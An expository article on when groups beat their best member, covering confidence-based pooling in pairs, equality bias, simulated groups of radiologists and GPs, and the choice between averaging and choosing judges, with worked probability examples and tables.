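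Koriat found that the rule helped pairs more when they agreed less often. In another study, 50 students answered the same questions twice, a week apart, and the rule picked each student's more confident answer. On ordinary questions, the more confident answers were more accurate than the less confident ones by 2.7 percentage points, compared with 6.6 points when the two answers came from different people. One person's two answers correlated at 0.63 and two people's answers at 0.02, so answering twice adds much less than asking a second person.

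### Questions that mislead most people

Koriat's explanation for the gain also predicts when the gain should not occur. On this account, people become confident when the considerations that come to mind all support the same answer. Since people draw on much the same considerations, confidence follows the popular answer, which is usually correct. When the popular answer is wrong, as when people are asked whether Canberra or Sydney is the capital of Australia, the more confident of two people is more likely to be wrong.

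Koriat tested this by asking people which of two irregular lines was longer or which of two irregular shapes was larger, deliberately including many items that most people misjudge. On the ordinary items, the more confident answer was right 85.9% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the better member. On the misleading items, the more confident answer was right only 19.9% of the time, compared with 26.6% for the better member and 25.2% for the weaker one. The less confident answer was right 31.9% of the time.

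Someone applying the rule does not know in advance which items are misleading, so its overall benefit depends on how common they are. The rule gained 3.4 points on ordinary items and lost 6.7 on misleading ones. At those rates, it lowers the overall score once misleading items make up more than about a third of the total. General-knowledge questions showed a similar pattern, though the loss on misleading ones (19.2% against the better member's 23.1%) was small enough to be due to chance.

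This failure comes from shared errors rather than unequal ability, since the partners were still matched. Shared errors also limit large majorities, but here the people who make the shared mistake are more confident than those who answer correctly.

### Real pairs against the confidence rule

In *On Confidence in Individual and Group Decision-Making*, Bang (2015) applied Koriat's rule to 29 real pairs whose members differed more in ability. Each person marked an answer and a confidence level, and when the two disagreed, the computer picked one of them at random to decide for both. Partners in about half of the pairs could also talk. Bang could therefore compare each pair's decisions with the answers the rule would have produced on the same trials.

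The rule beat the better member when the partners had similar sensitivity and lost when the weaker had less than about 60% of the stronger's. The theoretical threshold is 41%, but small departures from the model's assumptions would be enough to explain the difference. If the two people's noise had a correlation of 0.28 instead of zero, the formula would give a threshold of 60%. Weaker observers may also fail to realise how poorly they see, and so report as much confidence as a sharp-eyed person would after the same impression. In the extreme case, the pair simply adds two raw impressions, and the threshold is 1/√3, or about 58%, the same as for a plain average of two numerical estimates.

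Rescaling confidence ratings to a common scale helped pairs of similar ability but hurt pairs with a ratio below about 0.6. If weaker people do report somewhat lower confidence, this may be because rescaling removes the only sign that they are weaker. A confidence rule for people of mixed ability should probably leave the ratings as they are. Bang also tried taking the faster answer, on the theory that people answer quickly when they are sure, but this beat the better member in only five of the 29 pairs.

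The real pairs did better than the confidence rule only when the weaker member had less than about 80% of the stronger's sensitivity. They seem to have noticed whose confidence was more reliable, since they more often followed the partner whose high ratings went with correct answers. Bang found no significant difference between pairs who could talk and pairs who could not, but all of them had the numerical markers, so this does not contradict the 2012 result about pairs who only talked.

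Conversation may add more when people have reasons to give. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2026), in *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, gave general-knowledge questions to 105 pairs of students, who sometimes discussed their answers and sometimes only saw each other's answers and ratings. In pairs with at least one habitually confident member, discussion raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points over the members' own first answers, while seeing each other's answers and ratings raised it by about 5. Pairs of two unconfident people gained about the same amount from both. These gains are over the average individual, so they don't show whether the pairs beat their better member. Each condition also used only ten questions, and the accuracy scores were not very reliable.

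### Why the weaker partner gets too much say

Bahrami and colleagues originally explained this by suggesting that people convey only a single feeling of confidence. A listener cannot separate how strong the evidence was from how good the speaker's eyesight is, and so cannot discount the speaker's confidence properly. This explanation works when noise switches between partners at random, but it is much less convincing once feedback shows on trial after trial that the same person is usually wrong.

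Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015), in *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, measured how much weight people actually give a partner. They used the version of the task with confidence markers, in which one randomly chosen person decides for both after a disagreement. Bang, whose thesis describes the same experiments, explains how they estimated the weights. The person deciding forms the sum

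pₛ × rₛ + γ × pₒ × rₒ,

where the subscripts stand for "self" and "other". Each r combines an answer and its confidence in one number, from −5 for certainty about the first display to +5 for certainty about the second. Each p is the chance that the person is right, which the decider learns from feedback. A negative sum means choosing the first display and a positive sum the second. The remaining term, γ, captures any extra or reduced influence that the decider gives the partner. The researchers estimated it for each person from the decisions that person made, and compared the result with the weighting of an optimal decider.

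The first experiment involved 94 men, 30 in Denmark, 30 in Iran and 34 in China. Weaker members gave their partners too little weight, and stronger members gave their partners too much, almost as if the two were equally good. This pattern was the same in all three countries, which the researchers chose partly because their people differ in how far they trust others. In the World Values Survey, 52% of Chinese respondents but only 11% of Iranians agreed that most people can be trusted.

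Another 102 men took part in three further experiments, which gave people stronger reasons to stop weighting both partners' opinions equally. Some saw a running score of their own and their partner's performance, some had partners whose ability was very different from their own, and some earned money for accurate joint decisions. People still tended towards equal weights in every case. The results from pairs with very different abilities matter most, because when partners are nearly equal, luck partly determines which one counts as weaker, and treating them alike is hardly a mistake.

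Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015), a University College London release about the study, gives the example of people who live together. They are likely to give everyone's views equal weight when they choose utility suppliers and divide bills, although it might be better to listen more to whoever understands money best. Suppose, for illustration, that one of two housemates is right in 70% of their disagreements. Always following that person would settle 70% of them correctly, while taking turns to decide would settle only half correctly.

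People adjust for a partner's reliability, which fits Bang's finding that unequal pairs outperformed the confidence rule, but they don't adjust enough.

There are several possible explanations for why partners give each other's opinions equal weight, and the experiments do not show which is right. People are poor judges of their own ability relative to others. Both the least and the most competent tend to think they are about as good as everyone else. Bahrami and colleagues suggested in 2012 that partners may feel obliged to treat each other as equals, or that the weaker one wants to make a difference to the outcome. According to *Making better decisions in groups*, equal treatment may also avoid conflict or spread the responsibility for hard decisions. Money and a running score would not remove these social motives, which may be why partners still weighted their opinions equally.

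Partners also come to express similar levels of confidence as they work together. Blanchard and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which this matching helped partners of similar ability because it put their ratings on the same scale, but helped less when their abilities differed. If a weak observer learns to sound as sure as a strong one, the strong one has less warning that the weak one may be wrong.

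Telling people to trust themselves more is no remedy. *Oxytocin Effect on Collective Decision Making* describes an earlier experiment in which testosterone made both members of a pair more inclined to keep their own answers. This was an improvement for the better members, but the weaker ones also held on to their answers, and the pairs' joint performance got worse. Under oxytocin, better members followed their partners less and weaker members followed theirs more, which should help a pair. But this pattern appeared only in an exploratory analysis of the period from 49 to 60 minutes after the dose, and the researchers had predicted the opposite, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

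### From faint images to expert judgment

The 41% threshold cannot be applied directly to doctors or other specialists. It is a ratio of the slopes of two curves, and the accuracies that correspond to it change with the difficulty of the case. It also assumes two people whose judgments have independent noise and who settle their disagreements by confidence. Bahrami and colleagues left it to future research to test whether the threshold holds for other kinds of joint decision.

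The experimenters created the largest differences in ability by degrading one person's images. That person had a worse view of what the partner saw and knew nothing that the partner didn't. But specialists can also differ in what they know. A radiologist who is less accurate overall may have seen far more cases of one rare condition, and a single sensitivity score for each person doesn't capture that knowledge.

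Two doctors reading a scan can look at it again, and one can point out a shadow the other missed. In the contrast task, the striped patches disappear after 85 milliseconds, so the pair can discuss only how sure each person feels. Conversation might therefore help specialists more than it helped these pairs. It might also do more harm, because a specialist may have to contradict a head of department. The pairs in these experiments were mostly students of equal standing, and those in the 2012 study already knew each other.

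Confidence may also mean something different among specialists. In the contrast task, people are right more often than not, and their confidence is a fair guide to when they are right. Koriat's experiments with misleading lines show that confidence is no longer a good guide when a case fools most people who look at it. Specialists who trained on the same textbooks may well be fooled by the same cases, but experiments with striped patches can't measure how often they meet them.

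In the experiments, the odd patch was also equally likely to be in either display, and both mistakes were equally bad. In cancer screening, nearly everyone is healthy, and missing a tumor is usually worse than a false alarm. A rule that makes a pair more accurate overall could still be wrong for a clinic if it correctly clears more healthy patients but misses a few more tumors.

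## Doctors' independent readings combined into simulated groups

Experimenters had to add noise to one person's images to make partners very unequal in the contrast task. Doctors already differ in accuracy, and researchers have large collections of cases that many doctors judged independently. Researchers can combine these judgments into simulated groups and compare each group with its most accurate member.

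Researchers choose, say, three doctors who read the same images, apply a pooling rule to their answers on each image, and score the results against the true diagnoses. They also score each doctor alone, record how far the group is ahead of or behind the best one, and repeat the process with another three. The 101 radiologists in one collection of mammogram readings could form 166,650 different trios, more than anyone could assemble as real committees.

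### Breast and skin cancer

In 2016 a team led by Ralf Kurvers of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development asked when a group of doctors beats its best member. They used two existing collections of diagnoses. In the first, 101 radiologists had made 16,813 judgments of 182 mammograms, each time deciding whether to recall the woman for further tests. In the second, 40 dermatologists had each judged 108 magnified images of skin lesions.

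The team tried two pooling rules. The confidence rule, which Koriat had used with pairs of students, adopts the answer of the most confident member. The team applied it to groups of two, three and five doctors, and applied majority vote to groups of three and five.

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports that, under both rules, groups beat their best doctor only if the members were similarly accurate. If their accuracy differed too much, the group's diagnoses were worse than the best doctor's. This held for different group sizes, and whether the best doctor was outstanding or mediocre.

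The explanation is the same as for Ana and her colleagues. The confidence rule doesn't prevent the losses, because a weaker doctor can be very sure of a wrong diagnosis.

Kurvers's team recommends relying on the best diagnostician when abilities within a group differ too much. It also proposes similar accuracy as a key criterion for forming groups, such as pairs of radiologists who independently read the same mammograms. The first recommendation follows from the results if someone knows who the best diagnostician is. The second is more doubtful, because a clinic wants to diagnose as many patients correctly as it can, which is a different goal from having each group beat its best member.

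Suppose a clinic has six radiologists who err independently. Three are right 90% of the time and three are right 70% of the time. The clinic splits them into two trios, and each trio reads half of the images and decides by majority:

| Arrangement | First trio | Second trio | Clinic's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar radiologists together | 97.2% (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | 78.4% (0.7, 0.7, 0.7) | 87.8% |
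| Mixed | 93.6% (0.9, 0.9, 0.7) | 86.8% (0.9, 0.7, 0.7) | 90.2% |

When similar radiologists are grouped together, both trios beat their best member. In the mixed arrangement, the second trio is less accurate than its best member, but the clinic diagnoses more patients correctly overall. A patient's chance of a correct diagnosis also depends less on which trio they get.

### How different is too different?

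In the 2018 study of spine images, Kurvers and colleagues found where the advantage disappears. They measured how much a trio's members differed by taking the average of the three pairwise differences in Youden's index:

(|J₁ − J₂| + |J₁ − J₃| + |J₂ − J₃|)/3.

The majority beat the best rater when the average difference between pairs of raters' scores was below about 0.17, and lost when it was above. For three people, this average is two thirds of the distance between the highest and lowest scores, so the majority could still win with the top and bottom raters up to about 0.26 apart. That is the difference between someone who classifies 90% of both the abnormal and the normal images correctly and someone who manages 77% of each. This gap of 13 percentage points is close to the largest at which, in theory, a majority of independent voters with accuracies of 80% to 90% can still beat its best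 member, although real raters share some of their errors.

Beyond that point the loss grows steadily. In the X-ray data, each 0.10 increase in the average difference lowered the majority's score by 0.08 relative to the best rater's. The same study covered magnetic resonance (MR) images, which 14 other chiropractors and radiologists had read in three sets of 100. For those images, each 0.10 increase lowered the majority's relative score by 0.16, about twice as much.

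A single cut-off is still a crude guide, because very different trios can have the same average difference. Suppose one trio has accuracies of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.75, and another has 0.9, 0.75 and 0.75. If each rater does equally well on normal and abnormal images, both trios have an average difference of 0.20, which is above the cut-off. But if the raters err independently, the first trio's majority is right 94.5% of the time, well above its best member's 90%, while the second trio's majority is right 90% of the time, the same as its best member. The result depends on whether the best rater has at least one strong colleague, which the average difference doesn't capture.

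Luck also inflates measured differences. The researchers estimated each rater's accuracy from 210 of the 300 X-rays, and only about 35 of those 210 were abnormal. Suppose two equally skilled raters each recognise 70% of abnormal images and 85% of normal ones. If their errors are independent, their scores on 210 images will differ by about 0.09 on average by chance, which is about half the 0.17 limit. Raters who share errors would differ less. A hospital that measured its doctors on more or fewer cases would therefore probably find a different limit.

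The evidence for the decline is also weaker than its statistics make it look, because the simulated groups overlap. The 13 X-ray readers form 286 trios, and each reader belongs to 66 of them. If one reader is clearly the best of the 13, that person is the best member of all 66, so one person's habits affect almost a quarter of the data. The regression treated the 286 trios as separate observations. The MR readers formed only 24 trios. The decline appeared in both sets of images, which is reassuring, but neither set can establish the limit precisely.

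On X-rays, unequal trios fell behind their best rater by raising more false alarms, while their true-positive rate relative to that rater's hardly depended on how unequal the members were. On MR images, they fell behind mainly by missing serious findings. Youden's index counts the two kinds of loss equally, although missing a spinal infection is worse for the patient than a false alarm.

### Why random groups of radiologists beat their best member

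A year before the cancer study, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*. Using the same mammogram readings, they drew 2,500 random groups of radiologists for each group size up to 15. On average, the groups caught more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than even their best-performing member.

Both results can be true because Wolf and colleagues averaged over all the groups they drew. Suppose four fifths of the groups beat their best member by four percentage points and the rest fall six points short. The average group is then two points ahead, even though one group in five would have done better by following its best radiologist. The 2016 analysis sorted groups by how similar their members were, which separated out the unequal ones. Both analyses used the same mammogram readings, so the doctors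 cannot explain the difference in results.

The average across groups is the right guide for a clinic that knows nothing about its radiologists' accuracy, because it is effectively picking a group at random. A clinic with good records can do better by checking whether its own radiologists are unequal in accuracy.

Wolf and colleagues compared three rules. The first was majority vote. The second was a quorum rule, which recalls a woman if the share of radiologists who want to recall her reaches a set threshold. In the main comparison, they set the threshold halfway between the members' average true-positive rate and their average false-positive rate. Individual radiologists recalled 76.2% of the women with cancer and 33.6% of those without, so the threshold was typically about 55%. The third was a quorum rule that gave each radiologist's vote a log-odds weight. They estimated the weights from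 half of the mammograms and applied them to the other half.

The weighted quorum rule was slightly more accurate than the unweighted one, which beat the majority rule. All three were more accurate than the best radiologist. In groups like these, most of the benefit comes from having several readings, and careful weighting adds little. The benefit levelled off at about nine radiologists.

A clinic can also set the quorum according to which errors it most wants to avoid. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. At one threshold, groups of five raised the true-positive rate to 86.1%, finding about 100 more cancers per thousand women with cancer than a single radiologist, with a similar false-positive rate. A higher threshold reduced the false-positive rate to 22.6%, or about 110 fewer false alarms per thousand women without cancer, while keeping the true-positive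 rate near a single radiologist's.

These gains are large, but they would have been much larger if the radiologists' errors had been independent. If five radiologists with the average rates erred independently, a simple majority would catch 91% of cancers and recall only 21% of healthy women. The real groups caught 86% even when they recalled about a third of healthy women, so the radiologists must have made many of the same errors.

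### General practitioners and free-text diagnoses

Reading a screening mammogram is a yes/no decision, but a general practitioner (GP) whose patient has chest pain has to choose among dozens of possible diseases. In *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024) used data from two earlier studies to simulate groups of three to nine British GPs. In one study, 260 GPs worked through nine written cases online. In the other, 30 GPs saw twelve patients played by actors. The GPs could ask for symptoms, examinations and test results, and then typed in a diagnosis. The researchers grouped synonyms for the same disease before counting votes.

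With so many possible answers, often no single diagnosis gets a majority, so the researchers used a plurality rule, which picks the most common diagnosis. The right answer can then win with less than half the votes. For example, if two of five GPs name the correct disease and the other three each name a different wrong one, the group is right.

They compared this equal vote with following the most confident GP or the one who had practised longest. The equal vote consistently beat the average GP, and by more in larger groups. Following the most confident GP helped a little in the written cases and not at all in the acted ones. Following the most senior GP generally gave worse results than asking a single GP at random.

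Following the most senior GP failed because seniority wasn't associated with accuracy. GPs with more years in practice were right slightly less often, but the difference could be due to chance. Based on an earlier study, Blanchard and colleagues had expected more senior GPs to be more accurate. They suggest that older GPs may be misled by memories of similar patients, or may be further from their training. *The potential of collective intelligence in emergency medicine* (Kämmer, Hautz and colleagues, 2017) found that, among medical students, following the most senior member did improve on the average individual. An extra year of medical school probably makes more difference to accuracy than an extra year of practice after twenty years.

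Confidence was a poor guide for two other reasons. GPs rated it on a scale of 1 to 8 or 1 to 10, and one doctor's 7 may be another's 5. They also seldom chose low ratings, even though many of their diagnoses were wrong, which suggests they were overconfident.

These results don't test the similar-competence condition, because the researchers compared the vote with the average GP and with two ways of picking one doctor, but never with the most accurate doctor in the group. Nine cases per GP would have been too few to identify that doctor reliably. The study does show that a plausible way of picking the best member, such as always deferring to the senior partner, can go badly wrong.

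The vote didn't help with every patient. It beat the average GP in eight of the nine written cases, but when GPs worked without computer help on the twelve acted cases, it lowered accuracy in five. The acted cases were harder, with individual GPs right 48% of the time, compared with 63% in the written ones. On the hardest cases, the most common diagnosis was often wrong, and a larger group was more likely to settle on it.

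Some GPs in both studies also used a computer program that listed possible diagnoses early in the consultation. It raised individual accuracy from 63% to 69% in the written cases and from 48% to 57% in the acted ones. In the written cases, a vote of three GPs without the program did about as well as one GP with it, and larger groups did better. In the acted cases, the program helped more than the vote. Voting among GPs who had used the program gave the most accurate diagnoses in both studies, probably because the program made the right diagnosis the most common one for more patients, and voting then increased that advantage.

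### Depending less on which doctor you get

Patients seldom choose who reads their scan, and the best radiologist in a region can't read every image. Even a group that falls short of its best member can therefore be useful if it makes the result depend less on who happens to be on duty. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2021), in *Pooling decisions decreases variation in response bias and accuracy*, measured this effect. They drew two experts at random and noted the difference between their true-positive rates. They then did the same with two separate groups of experts who decided by majority, and repeated each comparison 1,000 times:

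| Task | Experts and cases | Average difference between two experts | Between two groups of five | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 101 radiologists, 155 mammograms | 0.13 | 0.06 | 52% |
| Skin cancer | 40 dermatologists, 108 images | 0.13 | 0.06 | 54% |
| Fingerprints | 36 examiners, 44 pairs of prints | 0.17 | 0.10 | 41% |

Groups also differed less than individuals in how well they recognised healthy patients and prints from different people. Overall accuracy varied less among groups than among individuals in forecasting political events and in judging which of two cities was larger.

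Pooling would also give individual patients more consistent readings. For 71 of the 155 mammograms, two randomly chosen radiologists had at least a 40% chance of disagreeing. Two groups of five disagreed less often, and two groups of nine less often still.

Part of this follows from probability. If two people are each independently right with probability a, they disagree with probability 2a(1 − a), because one must be right and the other wrong. At an accuracy of 75%, they disagree on 37.5% of cases. A majority of five such people is right more often, 89.6% of the time, so two separate groups of five disagree on only 18.6% of cases.

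Agreement can also grow while accuracy falls. When each person is right less than half the time, larger groups agree with each other more often on the wrong answer. In the acted GP cases where voting lowered accuracy, a patient who asked a second group of GPs might well have heard the same wrong diagnosis and naturally found that reassuring. Kurvers and colleagues acknowledge this danger.

### Different thresholds for raising the alarm

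Two equally skilled radiologists can score differently because one recalls a woman at the slightest suspicion and the other waits for clearer signs. The 2021 study found large differences of this kind among radiologists, dermatologists and fingerprint examiners. This complicates the similar-competence condition, since some apparent differences in skill are due to differences in caution.

Suppose two radiologists can tell cancer from healthy tissue equally well. The first sets a balanced threshold, catching 77% of cancers and recalling 23% of healthy women. The second sets a much lower threshold, catching 93% of cancers but recalling 50% of healthy women. (These figures assume that the level of suspicion from each woman's image follows a bell curve, with the average for women with cancer 1.5 standard deviations above that for healthy women.) Their Youden's indices are 0.55 and 0.43, and the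 difference of about 0.11 comes entirely from where they set their thresholds.

If accuracy is the share of images classified correctly, the difference can be far larger. In a test set where one woman in ten has cancer, the first radiologist is right about 77% of the time and the second 54%. Youden's index is better for comparing doctors, but it doesn't remove the problem.

If three radiologists form the same impression of every image and differ only in their thresholds for recalling a woman, their majority vote always matches the middle radiologist's answer. When the middle one recalls a woman, so does the one with the lowest threshold, and when the middle one doesn't, neither does the one with the highest. The vote removes the extremes but adds no information, so it can't beat the best member. Real radiologists also notice different things, which allows a vote to improve on all of them.

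Some groups could therefore lose to their best member because of their members' thresholds. If most members are too quick to raise an alarm, a majority vote will be too, and a colleague with a more sensible threshold will beat it. Requiring four votes out of five might fix this with the same members. The 2016 study used only majority and confidence rules, so it doesn't show how many of its unequal groups would have stopped losing to their best member under a better quorum.

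### From test sets to clinics

All of these doctors knew they were taking part in a study, and nobody's treatment depended on their answers. The spine readers also saw far more abnormal images than they would in practice. Abnormal images made up 17% of the X-rays and, on the stricter of two definitions, about 31% of the MR images. Doctors who expect to find something wrong may look harder or report a problem more readily. Kurvers and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that the gains they found would be the same size in clinics.

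False alarms also matter much more when a disease is rare. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer. At the average rates in the mammogram study, a single radiologist would catch about four of the cancers and recall about 334 healthy women. A group of five with the higher quorum would catch as many cancers but recall only about 225 healthy women. This would spare more than 100 women an unnecessary follow-up, but it requires five readings of every mammogram.

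The "true" diagnosis sometimes comes from a vote among experts. For the spine MR images, two experienced radiologists decided what was abnormal, and a third settled their disagreements. If those experts and the 14 readers had learned the same habits, some shared mistakes would count as correct answers, and a majority of readers would look more accurate than it was. Leaving out the six images on which the experts disagreed gave similar results, but that check can't detect mistakes on which they agreed. The mammogram and skin studies are stronger here because patient follow-up established who had cancer.

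The doctors in these simulated groups never talk to each other. In much of Europe, two radiologists read each mammogram separately and then discuss it if they disagree. Wolf and colleagues argue that combining readings by automatic rules avoids groupthink and saves the time of a meeting, but their data include no discussions to compare with the votes.

They also suggest having two radiologists read each mammogram and adding others only if those two disagree. This could save a lot of time in a clinic, where most images are probably unambiguous. It would save much less on the test mammograms, where two radiologists had at least a 40% chance of disagreeing on nearly half of the images. It would also miss any cancer that the first two both overlooked.

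## Finding the best rater before the answers are known

A clinic can follow its best radiologist only if it knows who that is, and past results can mislead. The Wall Street Journal surveys about 50 economists every six months, and in the second half of 2005 the most accurate was Sung Won Sohn. In the next half-year, his forecasts of economic growth and inflation ranked 34th and 32nd. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012), an unpublished draft of a study that appeared in 2014, uses this case to introduce a choice between following the top forecaster, averaging everybody and averaging a few of the best.

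### How often a short test misleads

Suppose one rater is truly right 85% of the time and another 75%, and they err independently. A manager tests both on n cases, hires whoever scores higher and tosses a coin if they tie. The stronger rater leads by ten points on average, but the lead varies from test to test with a standard deviation of

√((0.85 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.25)/n).

With 20 cases, that is about 12.5 points, which is more than the lead itself. If the lead roughly follows a bell curve, the manager hires the wrong person this often:

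| Cases in the test | 85% against 75% | 85% against 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21% | 34% |
| 50 | 10% | 25% |
| 100 | 4% | 18% |
| 200 | 0.6% | 9% |

A small gap is hard to detect, but missing it lowers accuracy only slightly. After a 50-case test, the rater the manager chooses is right 84.0% of the time on average with the first pair and 83.7% with the second.

Although shared errors make a vote less accurate, they make raters easier to rank, because a case that both raters get wrong doesn't change the gap between their scores. If the first pair's errors have a correlation of 0.3, the chance of choosing the less accurate rater after 50 cases falls from 10% to about 7%.

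Having more candidates makes the best rater harder to identify. If one rater is right 85% of the time and nine others are right 75% of the time, the best one gets the top score on a 50-case test only a little more than half the time. Each of the nine has a small chance of beating the best rater by luck, but the chance that at least one of them does is much larger.

### The top score is partly luck

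Suppose ten raters each have a true accuracy of 80%, so there is no best member to find. On 50 cases, each rater's score has a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points. The highest of ten independent scores lies about 1.54 standard deviations above the average, so the top rater will score near 89%. On the next 50 cases, the same person will probably score about 80%.

A study that compares a group with its top scorer on the same cases therefore holds the group to a standard that no one choosing a rater in advance could reliably meet. Suppose the ten raters' errors have a correlation of 0.4, which lowers the expected top score to about 87%, and their vote is right 85% of the time. Each rater's true accuracy is 80%, so the vote is five points better than any of them, but the study will probably show it about two points below the top scorer.

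Luck can also make it look as though similar competence helps a group beat its best member. Imagine three equally skilled raters who all score 80% on one set of cases, and 90%, 80% and 70% on another. Their average is the same both times, so their vote will probably do about equally well. But on the second set the raters look unequal, and the vote has to beat 90% rather than 80%. If researchers measure both the members' similarity and the best member's lead on the same cases, groups that look unequal will tend to do worse against their best member even if nobody differs in skill.

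Using separate cases removes both problems. Kurvers and colleagues did this in their spine study, so the decline they found in unequal groups can't come from this kind of luck.

### Agreement as a substitute for an answer key

Often there are no known answers to check raters against. A hospital may have thousands of past readings but no follow-up to show which were right. Choosing the most senior rater may not help, since Blanchard and colleagues found that seniority did not predict accuracy among GPs.

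Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, propose looking at how often each person agrees with the others. Suppose a rater with accuracy pᵢ and a colleague with accuracy p answer the same yes/no questions and err independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their expected agreement is

pᵢp + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − p).

For two raters i and j compared with the same colleague, the difference in expected agreement is

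(pⱼ − pᵢ)(2p − 1).

If a colleague is right more than half the time, the more accurate of two raters will agree with that colleague more often. With a colleague who is right 75% of the time, a rater who is right 85% of the time agrees on 67.5% of cases, and one who is right 75% of the time agrees on 62.5%. The ten-point gap in accuracy becomes a five-point gap in agreement, so ranking raters by agreement takes more cases than marking them against known answers.

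In practice, nobody knows which colleague is reliable, so the method averages each person's agreement with everyone else. In a pool of N people, the difference becomes

(pⱼ − pᵢ) × (N − 2)/(N − 1) × (2p̄ − 1),

where p̄ is the average accuracy of everyone except the two being compared. With only two people the difference is zero, since each agrees with the other equally often. In a pool of three, the factor (N − 2)/(N − 1) halves the signal.

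Kurvers and colleagues checked the prediction on four collections of judgments with known answers. They used rank correlations, where 1 would mean that ordering people by agreement and by accuracy gave the same list:

| Task | People and cases | Correlation between agreement and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 101 radiologists, 155 mammograms | 0.56 |
| Skin cancer | 40 dermatologists, 108 images | 0.83 |
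| Political forecasts | 90 forecasters, 94 events | 0.84 |
| Which city is larger | 99 students, 1,000 pairs | 0.84 |

They then ranked people by agreement on some cases and measured their accuracy on others. About 20 to 30 cases were enough to identify people who were reliably better than average, which is easier than identifying the single best person. Trios whose members often agreed also made more accurate majority decisions, mainly because their members were individually more accurate. Strong performers tended to give the same answers, whereas weak performers made different mistakes from one another.

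Choosing raters by how much they agree with others fails when most people share an error. On cases where the majority was wrong, people who agreed more with others were no more likely to be right. A radiologist who notices something everyone else overlooks scores lower on agreement. Koriat found the same weakness in confidence, since people are also more confident when they choose the popular answer.

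Shared errors within part of a group can reverse the ranking. In the earlier example, one rater is right 90% of the time, and three others are right 70% of the time and always give identical answers. The best rater agrees with each of the others on 66% of cases. Each of those three agrees with the other two on every case and with the best rater on 66%, which averages about 89%. The method would therefore rank the best rater last, although the group's average accuracy is well above one half. Kurvers and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of uneven correlation can make the method fail, though they saw no sign of it in their four collections.

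Agreement also doesn't show how much people differ in accuracy. Converting a gap in agreement into a gap in accuracy requires knowing the others' average accuracy, which is unknown without the answers. So a clinic could use agreement to decide which doctor to favour, but not to judge whether its doctors are similar enough in accuracy for a vote to beat the best of them.

### When to average and when to choose

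In 2009, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick published a model of when to average two people's numerical estimates and when to choose one. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, explain that the better strategy depends on how much the two people differ in ability, how likely the chooser is to detect the difference, and how much their information overlaps. Averaging is more accurate in most situations, but choosing is more accurate when the difference in ability is large and easy to see, and its advantage grows if both people are biased in the same direction.

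A short calculation shows how demanding these conditions are. Let m be the weaker person's expected squared error divided by the better person's, and assume that neither tends to guess high or low and that their errors are independent. Choosing the better person with probability P beats averaging when

P > (3m − 1)/(4(m − 1)).

| Weaker person's typical error, relative to the better person's | Chance of choosing correctly must exceed |
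|---|---|
| Up to 1.73 times | Choosing can't win |
| 2 times | 92% |
| 3 times | 81% |
| 5 times | 77% |

If two people's errors are uncorrelated, choosing one estimate beats averaging both only if the chooser picks the more accurate person more than 75% of the time, however large the gap in accuracy. Averaging a perfect estimate with a terrible one halves the terrible one's error, which cuts its squared error to a quarter. The chooser must therefore pick the terrible estimate less than a quarter of the time to beat averaging. The chooser can be right less often when the two people tend to err in the same direction, because averaging then cancels less of the error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 and one person's typical error is twice the other's, being right 75% of the time is enough to match averaging, compared with 92% if the errors are uncorrelated.

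People choose one estimate instead of averaging far more often than is justified. Mannes and colleagues report that in one of Soll and Larrick's studies, people who received advice kept their own estimate 36% of the time, adopted the adviser's 10% of the time, and settled near the midpoint only 17.5% of the time.

One reason is that many people misunderstand averaging. Mannes and colleagues told 96 adults about five forecasters who missed a film series' attendance by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people on average, then asked how far off the average of the five forecasts would be. Sixty-seven answered 30, which would be right only if all five forecasters always erred in the same direction.

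Bednarik and Schultze add a third option, weighting the two estimates by perceived ability, which reduces the damage from misjudging ability. Suppose an adviser's squared error is half of yours, but you overrate your own relative accuracy threefold and so think you are the better judge. If you choose one estimate, you keep your own and gain nothing. Weighting by your mistaken belief still cuts your squared error by 56%, and plain averaging cuts it by 62.5%. Weighting works best when the difference in ability is fairly large and you have a rough idea of it.

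### Averaging a few top-ranked judges

Ranking people and averaging the top few is easier than finding the best one, since a mistake in the ranking usually brings in someone nearly as good. Mannes and colleagues tested this on two collections of numerical judgments. The first held 31,700 estimates of quantities such as temperatures, distances and prices, from nearly 1,400 people in 40 laboratory datasets. The second held about 28,000 forecasts of six American economic indicators that professional economists made between 1969 and 2009.

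They ranked judges on earlier questions only, so no method had the benefit of hindsight. The table shows how much smaller each method's error was than the average judge's. The rows for top-ranked judges average the results for groups of two to ten:

| Method | Laboratory estimates | Economists' forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average everyone | 37% | 21% |
| Follow the best on the latest question | 12% | 15% |
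| Follow the best on the whole record | 25% | 10% |
| Average the top few on the latest question | 34% | 26% |
| Average the top few on the whole record | 42% | 24% |

Following the best judge was the worst policy in both collections, whichever past record was used to pick that person. In the laboratory data, averaging the top few judges did about as well as averaging everyone. For the economists, it did as well or slightly better. The number of judges needed depended on the record used to rank them. When the ranking used only the latest question, no small group beat the full laboratory average, but the average of the top three economists beat that of their whole panel.

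People given the choice don't exploit this well. In another experiment, 80 students used forecasts from 11 economists, whose past errors they could see, to predict an interest rate over 24 periods. Students who could pick either one economist or the average of all 11 picked a single economist 80% of the time. Others could also average any subset, and did so in 59% of their choices, most often with two economists. Only 16 of the 80 students beat the policy of always averaging all 11. Always averaging the three most accurate economists from the previous period would have beaten that policy slightly.

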